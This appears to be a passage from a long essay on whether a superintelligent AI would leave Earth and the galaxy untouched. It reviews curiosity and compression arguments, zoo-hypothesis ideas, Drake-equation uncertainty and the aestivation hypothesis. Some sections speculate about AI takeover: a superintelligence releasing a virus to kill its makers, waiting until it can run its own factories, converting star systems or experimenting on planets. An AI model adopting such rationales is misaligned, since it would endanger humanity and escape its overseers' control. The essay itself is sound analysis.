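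If a better compression of the world means better predictions, then almost any agent has a reason to improve its compression, whatever its goals. To do that, it needs data containing patterns it doesn't yet have. On this view, running a simulation is the reverse of learning, because it only unpacks the simulation's rules, a compressed form the AI already has. New patterns have to come from outside, where complexity is scarce because most of the universe is empty space, gas and rock. Life on Earth, including human civilization, is the richest known source. Destroying it would deprive the AI of training data, and interfering with it would contaminate that data, so once its own survival was secure, the AI should leave Earth alone and observe it.

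The argument's test case is an AI that maximizes paperclips. As it expands, it might meet another expanding AI that maximizes screwdrivers. It can't know which patterns would help it win, so it has a reason to preserve any source of new ones. This extends Lane's point about rivals from keeping the facts already collected to keeping their source as well.

The claim about simulation is right in one sense. A million-bit simulation program with no outside input can't produce anything that takes much more than a million bits to describe, however long it runs, because the program itself describes the output. Feeding it random numbers would add bits, but they wouldn't be information about the world.

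But an agent can learn a great deal by working out the consequences of rules it already has. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games. By playing against itself, it learned within a day to beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Its skill was already implicit in the rules, so training added almost nothing in terms of description length, even though it gave the program what it needed to win.

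An AI can learn a lot from simulations, but not which of many possible things actually happened. A simulation could show what kinds of organism might live on a planet with a given chemistry, but not which of them do. Facts about what actually exists or happened are the strongest candidates for information that computing power can't replace. They are a reason to visit a living world, though not necessarily to spare it, since an AI might scan it once and keep the copy.

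### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has made a similar argument about how to build a safe AI. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would create a truth-seeking AI called TruthGPT. He argued that "an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to annihilate humans" because they are an interesting part of it, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* also quotes a video clip, without giving its date, in which he calls for AI to be "maximally curious".

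Musk explained the idea at greater length in February 2026, in an interview with the podcasters Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. He said Earth is much more interesting than Mars because Mars is mostly rocks, and he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. In his view, eliminating humanity would free only enough material for slightly more robots, all much the same, and the AI would lose the information associated with humanity. When Patel asked why it would care about human consciousness, Musk replied that these were only probabilities.

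He repeated the argument to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the interview, he said that an AI that wanted to explore would naturally regard human civilization as a valuable sample of evolution. He expected it to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, setting a boundary and otherwise leaving them alone.

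Musk wants developers to build curiosity into AI, so his argument, unlike Lane's, doesn't require curiosity to be useful for almost every goal. This avoids the objection that a rational agent might have no use for knowledge. But the argument doesn't apply to AIs whose builders wanted something else, or tried to make them curious and failed.

In his point about robots, he compares a small gain in quantity with the loss of something rare, and a simple formula can make the comparison more precise. Suppose an AI computes with R stars and can study D living worlds, and the value it gets from learning is ln R + ln D, so that a 1 per cent increase in either is worth the same. One more star adds about 1/R and one more living world adds about 1/D, so a living world is worth R/D stars. With a hundred billion stars and a million living worlds, each world is worth 100,000 stars. If there were ten billion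 living worlds, each would be worth only ten. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would value learning in this way, and the comparison fails for an AI that just wants as many stars as possible. But the formula shows how an AI with plenty of computing power could prefer a new source of data to another star.

Patel objected that humans needn't be the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that humans are more interesting than rocks, and that a variety of minds is worth more than many copies of the same robot. Patel then suggested that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot, which Musk's comparison with identical robots doesn't address. An AI could keep the humans as well, but it would then do so because they need few resources, not because nothing else could be as interesting.

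Musk's argument also doesn't explain why an AI would leave a whole star system alone. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that found only the Earth interesting could dismantle Mercury and Mars and capture nearly all the remaining sunlight while keeping life on Earth alive. Curiosity would explain an untouched Solar System only if engineering on this scale would disturb what the AI was studying, or if the dead planets were worth studying too.

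### What counts as interesting

All these arguments depend on what an AI would find interesting, and complexity alone is a poor guide to that. Specifying the exact state of every molecule in a litre of air would take nearly 10²⁴ bits, more than a hundred trillion times as many as a human genome contains. By that measure, nothing is more complex than random noise. An AI that valued only complexity would therefore have no reason to prefer a forest to a cloud of gas.

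The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since around 1990, and his theory avoids this problem. He proposed rewarding an agent for compression progress, meaning how much it improves its ability to compress what it has already observed. Let h be everything the agent has observed up to time t + 1, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs to store it. The compressor is p(t) before the agent learns from its latest observation and p(t + 1) afterwards. The reward is then

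r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h).

Both terms use the same observations, so the agent gets a reward only if it finds a shorter way to describe what it has seen, not merely for seeing something new.

For example, suppose an agent observes four sequences of 1,000 binary digits each. The first repeats a block it already knows. The second repeats the block 0110, which it has never seen before. The third comes from a biased coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, and the fourth comes from a fair coin. Assume that describing a repeated block takes 40 bits and recording the coin's bias takes 10. At first, the agent has no useful rule for the last three sequences, so it stores them digit by digit.

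| Sequence | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar repeated block | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| New repeated block | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| Biased coin | 1,000 | 479 | 521 |
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The fair coin's flips take the most bits to describe but give the agent no reward. The biased coin rewards the agent for discovering the bias, but gives nothing after that because the remaining 479 bits are essentially noise. Even the new block becomes boring once the agent has found the rule. The agent gets the most reward from data with patterns it hasn't found yet but can find.

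This answers the noise objection. Pressure and temperature summarize nearly everything predictable about a litre of air, so learning the exact positions of its molecules brings no further progress. A living world has patterns at many levels, including its chemistry, genetics and animal behaviour, and finding one can make others easier to see. But under this theory, an AI has no reason to keep studying a world once it stops making progress, so it might eventually lose interest.

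No general method can prove that a long sequence has no shorter description. The digits of pi pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, although a short program generates them all. An AI could therefore never be certain that it had learned all it could from a world, or even from static, so it would have to judge from experience where further study was likely to reveal something new.

Schmidhuber's definition is meant to keep curious machines from getting stuck on random noise, as some have. Many earlier designs rewarded an agent for prediction error, which works as long as the agent can eventually learn to predict whatever surprised it. It can never learn to predict random static on a television, so it may stop exploring and watch. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put such a television in a simulated maze and let their agent change the channel. The agent then took far longer to learn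 to reach its goal.

Later designs have largely dealt with this version of the problem. In 2020 Kuno Kim and colleagues tested an agent driven by learning progress in a simulated world where some objects moved at random and others moved in complex but learnable ways. The agent concentrated on the learnable ones. In 2022 Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead trained agents to estimate how much of their error was unavoidable and to ignore that part. These results show that a curious machine need not fixate on random noise, but they come from small artificial environments and are weak evidence about what would hold a superintelligence's attention.

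A curious AI might interfere with what it studies, which is a bigger problem for the information argument than noise. Schmidhuber's agent is supposed to choose actions that will improve its compressor, including experiments. It might learn faster by changing a planet's climate and recording which species survived than by only watching. The formula doesn't include the welfare of whatever the agent studies, so a war could be at least as rewarding as peace. Compression progress would lead an AI to leave a living world alone only if it expected to learn more from the world undisturbed than by experimenting on it.

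## Why it might prefer worlds with independent histories

An AI that experiments on a living world can no longer find out how that world would have developed on its own. Under the history argument, this is the main loss, and friendly contact causes it as surely as conversion does.

Suppose an AI had given the Europe of 1500 an encyclopedia of everything the AI knew. It would have lost little if it wanted information, because it could have recorded European life beforehand and then studied how people used the encyclopedia. But if it wanted Europe to have an independent history, it would have lost nearly everything, however much good the encyclopedia did, because every later European discovery would have owed something to the AI.

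The history argument also gives an AI a better reason to spare a whole star system, including its lifeless planets. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the difference. Without Mercury, physics on Earth would have taken a different course. Neighbouring stars matter too, because astronomers who saw a Dyson sphere around one of them would know that somebody else existed, and that alone could change what they did next.

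### From the zoo to the interdict

The astronomer John Ball introduced the idea to the scientific literature in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), which suggested that aliens may be almost everywhere and offered the wildlife-preserve explanation that Hart later rejected. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes Ball's prediction that "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found". The writer David Brin says in *Xenology* that such a wish to stay hidden makes these theories almost untestable.

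Watching a civilization for its whole history would not take unusual patience. Nielsen points out that the 10,000 years of human civilization would be 1 per cent of the lifetime of a civilization a million years old. A century is the same proportion of human civilization, and some human research programmes have run for longer than a century.

Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, sorted the possible reasons we are unaware of aliens into ten categories. The zoo hypothesis covers two, in which aliens study us discreetly and don't interfere. In two others, they dabble in our affairs or keep the Earth as a laboratory experiment. A merely curious AI might do any of these things, but an AI that valued independent histories would have to watch without interfering.

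Kuiper and Morris gave a reason for such restraint in 1977. In a passage Ball quotes, they warned that complete contact with a superior civilization, which would make its store of knowledge available to us, "would abort [our] further development". The concern is that a young civilization contacted too early would absorb the shared store of knowledge instead of adding to it. Ball agreed, mostly from a scientist's point of view. He didn't want to be a perpetual pupil and would rather discover something nobody else knew. Humans might prefer to be left alone for that reason, and an AI might prefer to leave them alone because a civilization that had learned everything from it would be unlikely to tell it anything new.

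In his interdict hypothesis of 1987, Martyn Fogg proposed that the first civilizations settled the galaxy long before humans appeared, and then agreed not to interfere with planets that had life, because knowledge had become the most valuable resource left. He also presented the idea to readers of the science fiction magazine *Analog* in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence and The Interdict Hypothesis* (1988).

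Deardorff, Haisch and colleagues (2005), in *Inflation-Theory Implications for Extraterrestrial Visitation*, likewise suggest that advanced civilizations may value knowledge from "uncontaminated species" more than talking with them. Their paper mainly argues that some UFO reports could be evidence of such visitors. The two ideas are hard to reconcile, since visitors who cared that much about contamination should have taken more care not to be seen.

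### Smart's transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart makes the most general case against contact in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations withdraw into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing, and eventually into something like a black hole. There, he suggests, they could compute and learn under ideal conditions and later merge with other civilizations that had done the same. This is extremely speculative. Nobody knows how to run a computer in such a place, let alone how a civilization could survive there. The claim that every civilization must end up this way rests on an analogy with the development of a living organism.

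Smart's argument about messages is easier to take seriously. Civilizations are so far apart, and each has so little time before it withdraws, that they could hardly ever hold a conversation and could only send messages or probes one way. Those that received the same message would become more alike, leaving less diversity to combine when they finally merged. Smart thinks advanced civilizations might therefore adopt an ethical rule against sending messages. He also uses the hypothesis to make predictions for radio and optical searches.

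The argument about messages works without black holes, as long as somebody later combines what the civilizations have learned. But Smart's inference that contact lowers diversity isn't always right. Two cultures that receive the same idea are no longer independent, but they may develop it so differently that variety increases. Buddhism spread from India to Japan and Tibet, where it took forms that none of these places would have produced separately. Contact reduces diversity only if it displaces more ideas and practices than it leads to.

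### Whether friendly contact does so much harm

Even a hint from outside can end a society's independence. In about 1821 Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, completed a writing system for his language. He knew that other people could make marks on paper stand for speech, and he worked out the rest himself. The result was original and useful, so contact added to the world's ideas. But nobody can now learn from his work whether the Cherokee would have invented writing on their own.

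An online textbook on alien life, also called *Xenology*, quotes a historian who thinks that contact drives development. In his view, sacred customs rarely change much until a people meets foreign ideas and techniques, and a military threat usually forces the change. He admits that contact may do harm more often than good. Human history partly supports both sides, but nearly all of its examples involve peoples with similar abilities. An AI millions of years ahead would have far more to give than to receive, so Kuiper and Morris's worry seems more apt.

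Ball thought aliens were unlikely to destroy our culture, because two cultures can exchange ideas only if they are at similar stages of development. But a superintelligence could presumably explain itself at whatever level it liked, so the gap in development wouldn't protect us from one that wanted to talk.

*Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe*, a paper from the California Institute of Technology, takes nearly the opposite view of contact's value. It agrees that even an exchange of radio signals could profoundly alter the societies involved, but it treats a galactic community as the next level of organization after planets, much as organisms are a level above cells. Cells in an organism give up their independence but together can do things that none could do alone. An AI that reasoned this way would try to bring young civilizations into the community, so the history argument also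 needs the claim that separate worlds produce more than connected ones.

No-contact rules also face a moral objection. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) quotes the novelist James Cambias, who finds in them "a mix of outrageous arrogance and equally overblown self-loathing". An AI that followed such a rule would have watched the Black Death kill a third of Europe's people when it could have supplied a cure. Brin is more sympathetic to the idea. In a 1983 paper quoted by Science Frontiers, he imagines an old species teaching later ones to respect the hidden potential of life, so that the sky is quiet like a nursery where adults lower their voices. An AI would often have reason to break the silence if it cared about the people on a world, but not if it cared only about what they might discover.

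Contamination can also be biological. Brin notes that microbes had the Earth to themselves for two billion years, and that visitors who were careless with their garbage during that time could have changed everything that followed. Heppenheimer (1979), in *Toward Distant Suns*, thought settlers could often avoid this. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and organisms on Earth use almost entirely right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids. If each choice is a matter of chance, settlers have three chances in four of differing from the local life in at least one of them. Their animals then couldn't live on the local food, so any that escaped would die. But a microbe that lived on sunlight and simple chemicals wouldn't need local food, and local predators might be unable to digest it. Different molecules also wouldn't stop ideas from spreading.

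### Ten civilizations and one idea

Independent histories could make it more likely that at least one civilization finds a given idea. Suppose ten civilizations each have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If their histories are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 89 per cent. If contact has merged their histories, they either all find it or all miss it, and the chance that at least one finds it is only 20 per cent.

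With a thousand such ideas, the independent civilizations would find about 893 between them and the merged ones about 200. Each civilization would find 200 on average in both cases, but the merged group's total is lower because all ten of its civilizations would find the same ideas.

This arithmetic also applies to the AI's own thinking. A billion copies of one mind will tend to miss the same ideas, so for this purpose they may count as little more than one history, however much computing power they have. An AI that suspected this would have a reason to want ideas from minds it had not shaped.

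Leaving civilizations alone also means letting some destroy themselves. If half did so before they could find the idea, each would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and the chance that at least one of the ten did would be about 65 per cent. That is still higher than the 20 per cent chance for a merged history that the AI keeps safe. In this example, independence does better unless more than about 89 per cent of civilizations destroy themselves first. An AI might do better still by secretly preventing the worst disasters, which would make it less strict about interference than Ball's zookeepers.

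Each additional world adds less to the chance of finding any given idea. With thirty independent worlds, the idea in the example would arise at least once 99.9 per cent of the time, so a thirty-first would add almost nothing. But if an idea has only a one-in-a-million chance of arising on each world, a million worlds would produce it only 63 per cent of the time. An AI with many living worlds would therefore value another mainly for ideas that hardly anyone ever has.

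The example assumes that chance matters in history, that discoveries don't converge, and that someone can collect the results. If chance didn't matter, worlds that began alike would develop alike. If discoveries converged, even worlds that began differently would arrive at the same ideas. Suppose that conditions common to all worlds determine whether some ideas are found, so that every world finds the same fifth of them and no world finds the rest. Whether a world finds any of the other ideas still depends on chance.

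| Share of ideas whose fate is the same everywhere | Ideas found by ten independent worlds | Ideas found by one merged history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 20% |
| Half | 55% | 20% |
| Nine tenths | 27% | 20% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, contact destroys nothing, because the ten histories were never really different. How much an AI would gain from restraint depends on which row is closest to the truth.

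### Contingency and convergence

Biologists have long disagreed about whether evolution would take the same course twice. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were run again from the distant past, small accidents would lead to a different outcome, almost certainly without humans. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied some of the same fossils, replied in *Life's Solution* that evolution repeatedly produces the same workable designs and that something like us was to be expected. Centauri Dreams' *Musings on Solitude and Contact* (2012) contrasts Conway Morris's view with that of Jacob Bronowski, who thought that evolution on other planets would not follow our path and that we might not even recognize the result as alive.

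Conway Morris gives many examples of convergent evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately. On each of the four largest Caribbean islands, anole lizards evolved similar sets of body types, such as short-legged ones that live on twigs. But the lizards are close relatives that started with nearly the same genes and faced similar forests. Life on another planet would share no ancestors with ours, so the lizards are a poor guide to how far it would converge with life on Earth.

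Richard Lenski began a more direct test in 1988, when he started growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor under identical conditions. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells. Only one evolved the ability to feed on the citrate in its broth when oxygen was present, and this took about 31,500 generations. Lenski's group then thawed earlier samples of that population and let them evolve again. The ability reappeared only in descendants of bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that an earlier chance mutation had made it easier to evolve. In 2016 another group found that bacteria could acquire the ability in fewer than 100 generations if citrate was the main food available. So an outcome that is rare under one set of conditions may be almost routine under another.

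Proteins show both convergence and chance. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, far more than life on any planet could produce. Yet evolution has several times produced the same arrangement of three amino acids for cutting other proteins, each time in a protein with a different overall shape. An AI that knew chemistry well might predict the cutting mechanism, but it would probably have to observe a particular planet to learn which proteins life there used.

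Evolution may produce intelligence repeatedly without producing the same ideas each time. Brin credits Kuiper with a strong argument that convergent evolution is common on Earth and might well happen elsewhere. Brin observes that small mammals gave rise to a civilization within about 65 million years of the disaster that killed the dinosaurs, and thinks that if humanity vanished, "mice" could probably do it again. But only one lineage has ever produced a civilization, and the mammals of Australia and Madagascar did not produce another during tens of millions of years of isolation. The history argument would work best if evolution were repeatable enough to produce many civilizations, but not so repeatable that they all thought alike.

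Human discoveries often look inevitable because several people make them independently, but this is weak evidence that separate histories would lead to the same ideas. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries, including calculus and natural selection. Newton and Leibniz had read many of the same books, as had Darwin and Wallace.

The Americas are a better test, because their peoples had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than ten thousand years. They developed farming, cities, writing and a symbol for zero, as people elsewhere did. They made wheeled toys but not carts, and never smelted iron. The Inca kept records in knotted cords, and Mesoamericans were making rubber balls about 3,000 years before Europeans saw rubber. The two histories converged much more on broad inventions than on particular ones. But they are only two histories, both of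 one species with the same kind of brain.

This pattern weakens the argument that an AI would want independent histories as a means to its other goals. Mathematics and physics are useful for almost any goal, but they are also the fields where different worlds are most likely to make the same discoveries, and where a superintelligence is most likely to be ahead already. Music and religion probably vary far more from world to world, but they are much less useful. The argument therefore depends on ideas that are both useful and easy to miss, as rubber was for Europeans. There may be a great many of these, particularly in biology, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many a superintelligence would miss. An AI that valued independent histories for their own sake would not need them to be useful, but its restraint would then depend on somebody having given it that value.

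### Collecting the results

Civilizations that never share their results can't use one another's ideas. *Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe* points out that news from the centre of the galaxy takes 30,000 years to reach us, and suggests that about 100,000 years is the shortest meaningful interval for a galactic community. A community a billion years old would have lived through only 10,000 such intervals, and all of human civilization would fit into a tenth of one. This delay would keep distant worlds partly independent even without a rule against contact. The delay would matter little to a patient AI with a hidden probe in each system, which could collect everything a world discovered without sharing anything in return.

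Kuiper and Morris imagined a young civilization eventually adding to the shared store of knowledge, which implies that contact is harmful only if it comes too soon. An AI that collected information in secret would never need to make contact. But it would have less reason to hide as the world it watched came closer to discovering its neighbours by itself, or to building a superintelligence that converged on what the AI already knew. By then the world might also have become the kind of threat that Lane expects an advanced civilization to remove.

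The argument's reliance on chance also makes it harder to explain why every AI would show restraint. Greater differences between histories make each one more valuable, but they also make the resulting AIs less likely to all adopt the same policy. Duncan Forgan's *Spatio-Temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis* (2011) describes Thomas Hair's proposal that the first civilization could secure agreement by being present at the beginning of later ones and guiding them towards a common culture. But that guidance would change the histories that the rule against contact was supposed to keep independent.

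## Other explanations of a sky that looks untouched

The sky could look untouched even if no AI cares about living worlds. Perhaps nobody has ever built an advanced AI within reach of us, or perhaps one exists but is waiting, hiding or content with what it has. Some of these explanations need fewer assumptions about alien minds than the information and history arguments do.

### Nobody came before us

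An empty galaxy is surprising only to someone who is confident that civilizations are common. That confidence usually comes from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961 to estimate the number N of civilizations in the galaxy that we could detect now:

N = R* · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each of those systems. Life appears on a fraction fl of the habitable planets, and intelligence appears on a fraction fi of the planets with life. A fraction fc of the intelligent species become detectable, and they stay detectable for L years.

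Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor in an estimate of how common civilizations are. In their toy example, the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range and repeats this many times, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time.

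Multiplying best guesses and averaging over random draws both give 100 civilizations. With random draws, however, most of that average comes from a few lucky combinations, which can give as many as 51,200. Half of all draws give an expected number below nine. Multiplying best guesses doesn't show this spread.

The real factors are far less certain than the ones in the example. Published estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues first picked a published value for each factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this to see how often N came out below 1, which they treat as being alone in the galaxy. They then replaced the published values with ranges of their own. The widest range by far is for the origin of life, where they use

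fl = 1 − e^(−λVt).

Here λ is how often life starts per unit of volume and time, V is the volume of suitable chemicals on a planet, and t is the time available. V alone could vary by 20 orders of magnitude, because life might need a thin film in a few unusual spots instead of a whole ocean. λ is much more uncertain, because the time needed to assemble a working molecule by chance grows exponentially with its size. They generously set the median of λVt at one origin of life per planet, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

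Finally, they adjusted the result for different kinds of evidence that the sky is empty.

| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published values, mixed at random | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Same, given no civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| Same, given none within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| Same, given no galaxy-spanning civilization in a large survey | 66% | 54% |
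| Same, given that no settlers ever reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The bottom row assumes that a spacefaring civilization would have settled here permanently and that we would have noticed. Anyone who expects such civilizations to show restraint rejects that assumption, so their estimate stays much closer to 52 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how little we know about the origin of life. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the uncertainty in fl leaves a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent. The wide range seems to reflect present ignorance fairly, but progress in chemistry could narrow it quickly.

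Life appeared early in Earth's history, which might suggest that it starts easily. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, consider this strong evidence that simple life is common. They also cite calculations that the median age of Earth-like planets is 6.4 billion years, so a typical one had a head start of nearly two billion years on ours. Sandberg and colleagues think early life is weaker evidence than it looks because of a selection effect. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, intelligent beings will tend to live on planets where life started early, however unusual those planets are. Life that had begun independently on Mars would be much better evidence that life starts easily, because we would exist whether or not it had.

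Simple life could also be common while intelligence is rare. The physicist Brandon Carter reasoned that if intelligence requires several very unlikely steps, the chance of completing n of them within a time t grows as tⁿ. With five such steps, the chance that intelligence appears in the first half of a planet's habitable life is only 1/32 of the chance that it appears at all. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, and those that did would usually produce it late. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that intelligence could be just as rare without any very unlikely step, because the universe's many ordinary dangers could together have the same effect. If worlds had an even chance of surviving each of thirty separate hazards, about one in a billion would survive them all.

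Before an AI can convert a galaxy, somebody must build a machine that can leave its home planet and maintain itself. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) suspects that this is the rare step. It requires industry beyond the home planet that AI can run, repair and extend with little help, which he guesses humanity is 50 to 200 years away from building. No known species has done this, so there is no record of how often anyone succeeds.

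### Civilizations that end early

Even if civilizations are common, something might nearly always stop them before they spread. The economist Robin Hanson called such a barrier a great filter. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is the filter.

Garrett argues that AI advances much faster than space travel because rockets and colonies are limited by energy and materials, while software largely isn't. A species would therefore probably build a superintelligence while it still lived on one planet, where a single disaster could end it. Rival states might put AI in charge of their weapons and blunder into a nuclear war that destroyed both people and machines. Or a superintelligence might conclude that its makers used too much energy and space, and release a virus to kill them.

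He estimates that a civilization would remain detectable for only 100 to 200 years. He takes the product of the other six Drake factors to be about 0.01, using optimistic values for the biological ones, so N = 0.01 L and the galaxy has one or two detectable civilizations at any time. Large radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at once, so they could easily have missed these civilizations.

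This explains radio silence much better than an unconverted Solar System. A virus that kills an AI's makers leaves the AI free to spread. Garrett himself says that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space, and he takes the absence of machine civilizations spanning whole star systems or galaxies as further evidence for a filter. But if the machines outlive their makers, he needs another explanation for why they don't spread.

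We can use his own numbers to calculate how reliable that something would have to be. If N = 0.01 L, a new civilization appears about once a century, which makes 100 million of them over ten billion years, however briefly each one lasts. If one in a million left behind an AI that spread, there would have been about a hundred such AIs, and a single one could have filled the galaxy. For at least an even chance that no such AI ever arose, the proportion could be no higher than about one in 140 million.

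Garrett's explanation works best if AI usually destroys its makers before it can do without them. An AI that still depended on its makers' power stations and chip factories would not survive without them. A war could easily destroy both, but an AI that planned ahead would wait until it could run the factories itself. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) describes how accelerating technology shortens the time in which we could detect a civilization. This may help to explain missing signals, but it has the same difficulty as Garrett's explanation, because a change of technology wouldn't stop a civilization's machines from spreading to other stars.

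### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI might also take control of the galaxy and then leave it almost unused while it waits for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, base this idea on Landauer's principle, which says that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 K, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, which the expansion sets. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Reversible computers would benefit too, because they have to erase bits to correct errors.

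According to the aestivation hypothesis, an AI that wanted as much computation as possible should save its energy and sleep. Aestivation is the biological word for sleeping through a hot summer. The hypothesis assumes that some civilizations matured long before ours, can spread widely, stay coordinated and hold their territory, and are nearly invisible while they wait.

The hypothesis is less vulnerable to the uniformity objection than most. If the first AI to spread can guard its region, latecomers don't have to share its policy. Since we exist, that AI can't have prevented young civilizations from appearing, so it would have to limit how far they develop or eventually bring them into its system.

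Waiting makes sense only if the AI is very unlikely to be destroyed in the meantime. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is equivalent to growth of about one part in 20 billion per year. An AI would do better to start computing now if its annual risk of destruction, or the annual rate at which it discounts the future, were higher than that. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković reply that a sleeping AI wouldn't experience the delay, and that a mature civilization would have reduced its risks to a minimum. The first point answers the objection about impatience, but the minimum risk would still have to be below about one in 20 billion per year.

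They also predict that we should see strong suppression of natural processes that waste the resources the AI is saving. Stars still shine freely, but this may not be decisive, because the Sun will radiate only about 0.07 per cent of its mass in ten billion years. An AI might tolerate that loss if it could eventually turn most of a star's mass into energy.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) found a more serious problem in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of the computer's memory and into something else. That can be anything that isn't already as disordered as it could be, but the aestivation argument assumes it has to be the background radiation.

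Suppose an AI has two bodies at different temperatures. An engine can use the heat flowing between them to clear the memory, pushing the entropy into the cooler body until both are equally warm. The number of bits this can erase is

(Smax − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the entropy the bodies start with and Smax is the most they could have with the same total energy. For a tonne of rock at 400 K and another at 200 K, it comes to about 10²⁸ bits. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in the formula, so the AI gains nothing by waiting for it to fall.

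Waiting would help only after the AI had taken control of all the matter it could reach and let it settle to a uniform temperature. Then a body at 300 K could erase about ten times as many bits if the AI waited for the sky to become ten times colder. Bennett and colleagues argue that even at that stage, the AI could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as a new place to put entropy, for as long as it had matter to build containers. The cooling sky is therefore an extra reason for an AI to seize matter, including cold, inert matter.

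Their model is simple, and they say a realistic treatment of the far future might change their conclusions about that period. The rebuttal looks sound for the present universe, with its hot stars and cold planets. It removes the main motive for aestivation and adds a motive for conversion.

Cold might instead attract AIs to particular places. Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilizations mainly want to process information, and suggest that they would migrate to the outer galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm their computers. But the cooling is modest. The paper's figures for radiation near the Sun imply that a perfectly black object that made no heat of its own would settle at about 3.5 K here. Twice as far from the galaxy's centre as the Sun, starlight would fall to about 7 per cent of its level here, but the cosmic background radiation would still hold the object at about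 2.8 K. Each joule would erase a quarter more bits, but the AI would have only about 7 per cent as many stars around it. Ćirković and Bradbury recognize that the lack of matter would limit the migration. An AI could also keep its computers on the outskirts and send machines inward to collect material.

### Hiding or staying at home

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the galaxy is full of civilizations that keep silent out of fear. None can be sure what the others intend, and a weak neighbour might overtake a strong one through sudden technological progress. Each therefore hides and destroys any other that reveals its position.

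Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for about two billion years. Haqq-Misra and Baum list oxygen and ozone among the gases that could reveal life to a distant telescope, and light carrying signs of Earth's oxygen crossed the galaxy long ago. An attacker might ignore microbes and wait for radio signals, but our earliest broadcasts have travelled only a little over 100 light years, and a weapon moving at a tenth of light speed would take about a thousand years to reach us from that distance. If technology can advance as suddenly as the theory supposes, that is too late. Fear also gives an AI a reason to occupy nearby systems before a rival does, as Naudé argues on grounds of self-defence, so it could as easily lead to expansion as to hiding.

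Most AIs might have no wish to expand, as the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They argue that natural selection rewarded organisms that competed successfully but would play no part in the development of machines, which "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". Such machines might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation in deep space. According to Ivliev, the astrophysicist Sergei Popov has similarly proposed that civilizations may hand their largest decisions to AI as they grow more complex, and that a rational AI might cancel galactic expansion if the only reasons for it were prestige and romance.

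Machines that lack aggression might still spread to other star systems. Omohundro's chess-playing AI would seek more computers to improve its game, and a contemplative machine could seek them to improve its thinking. Natural selection could also return once a few machines began to copy themselves and spread. Rees and Livio add that we won't be able to understand the motives of such machines. If so, we can't count on nearly all of them staying at home.

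### Limits to growth

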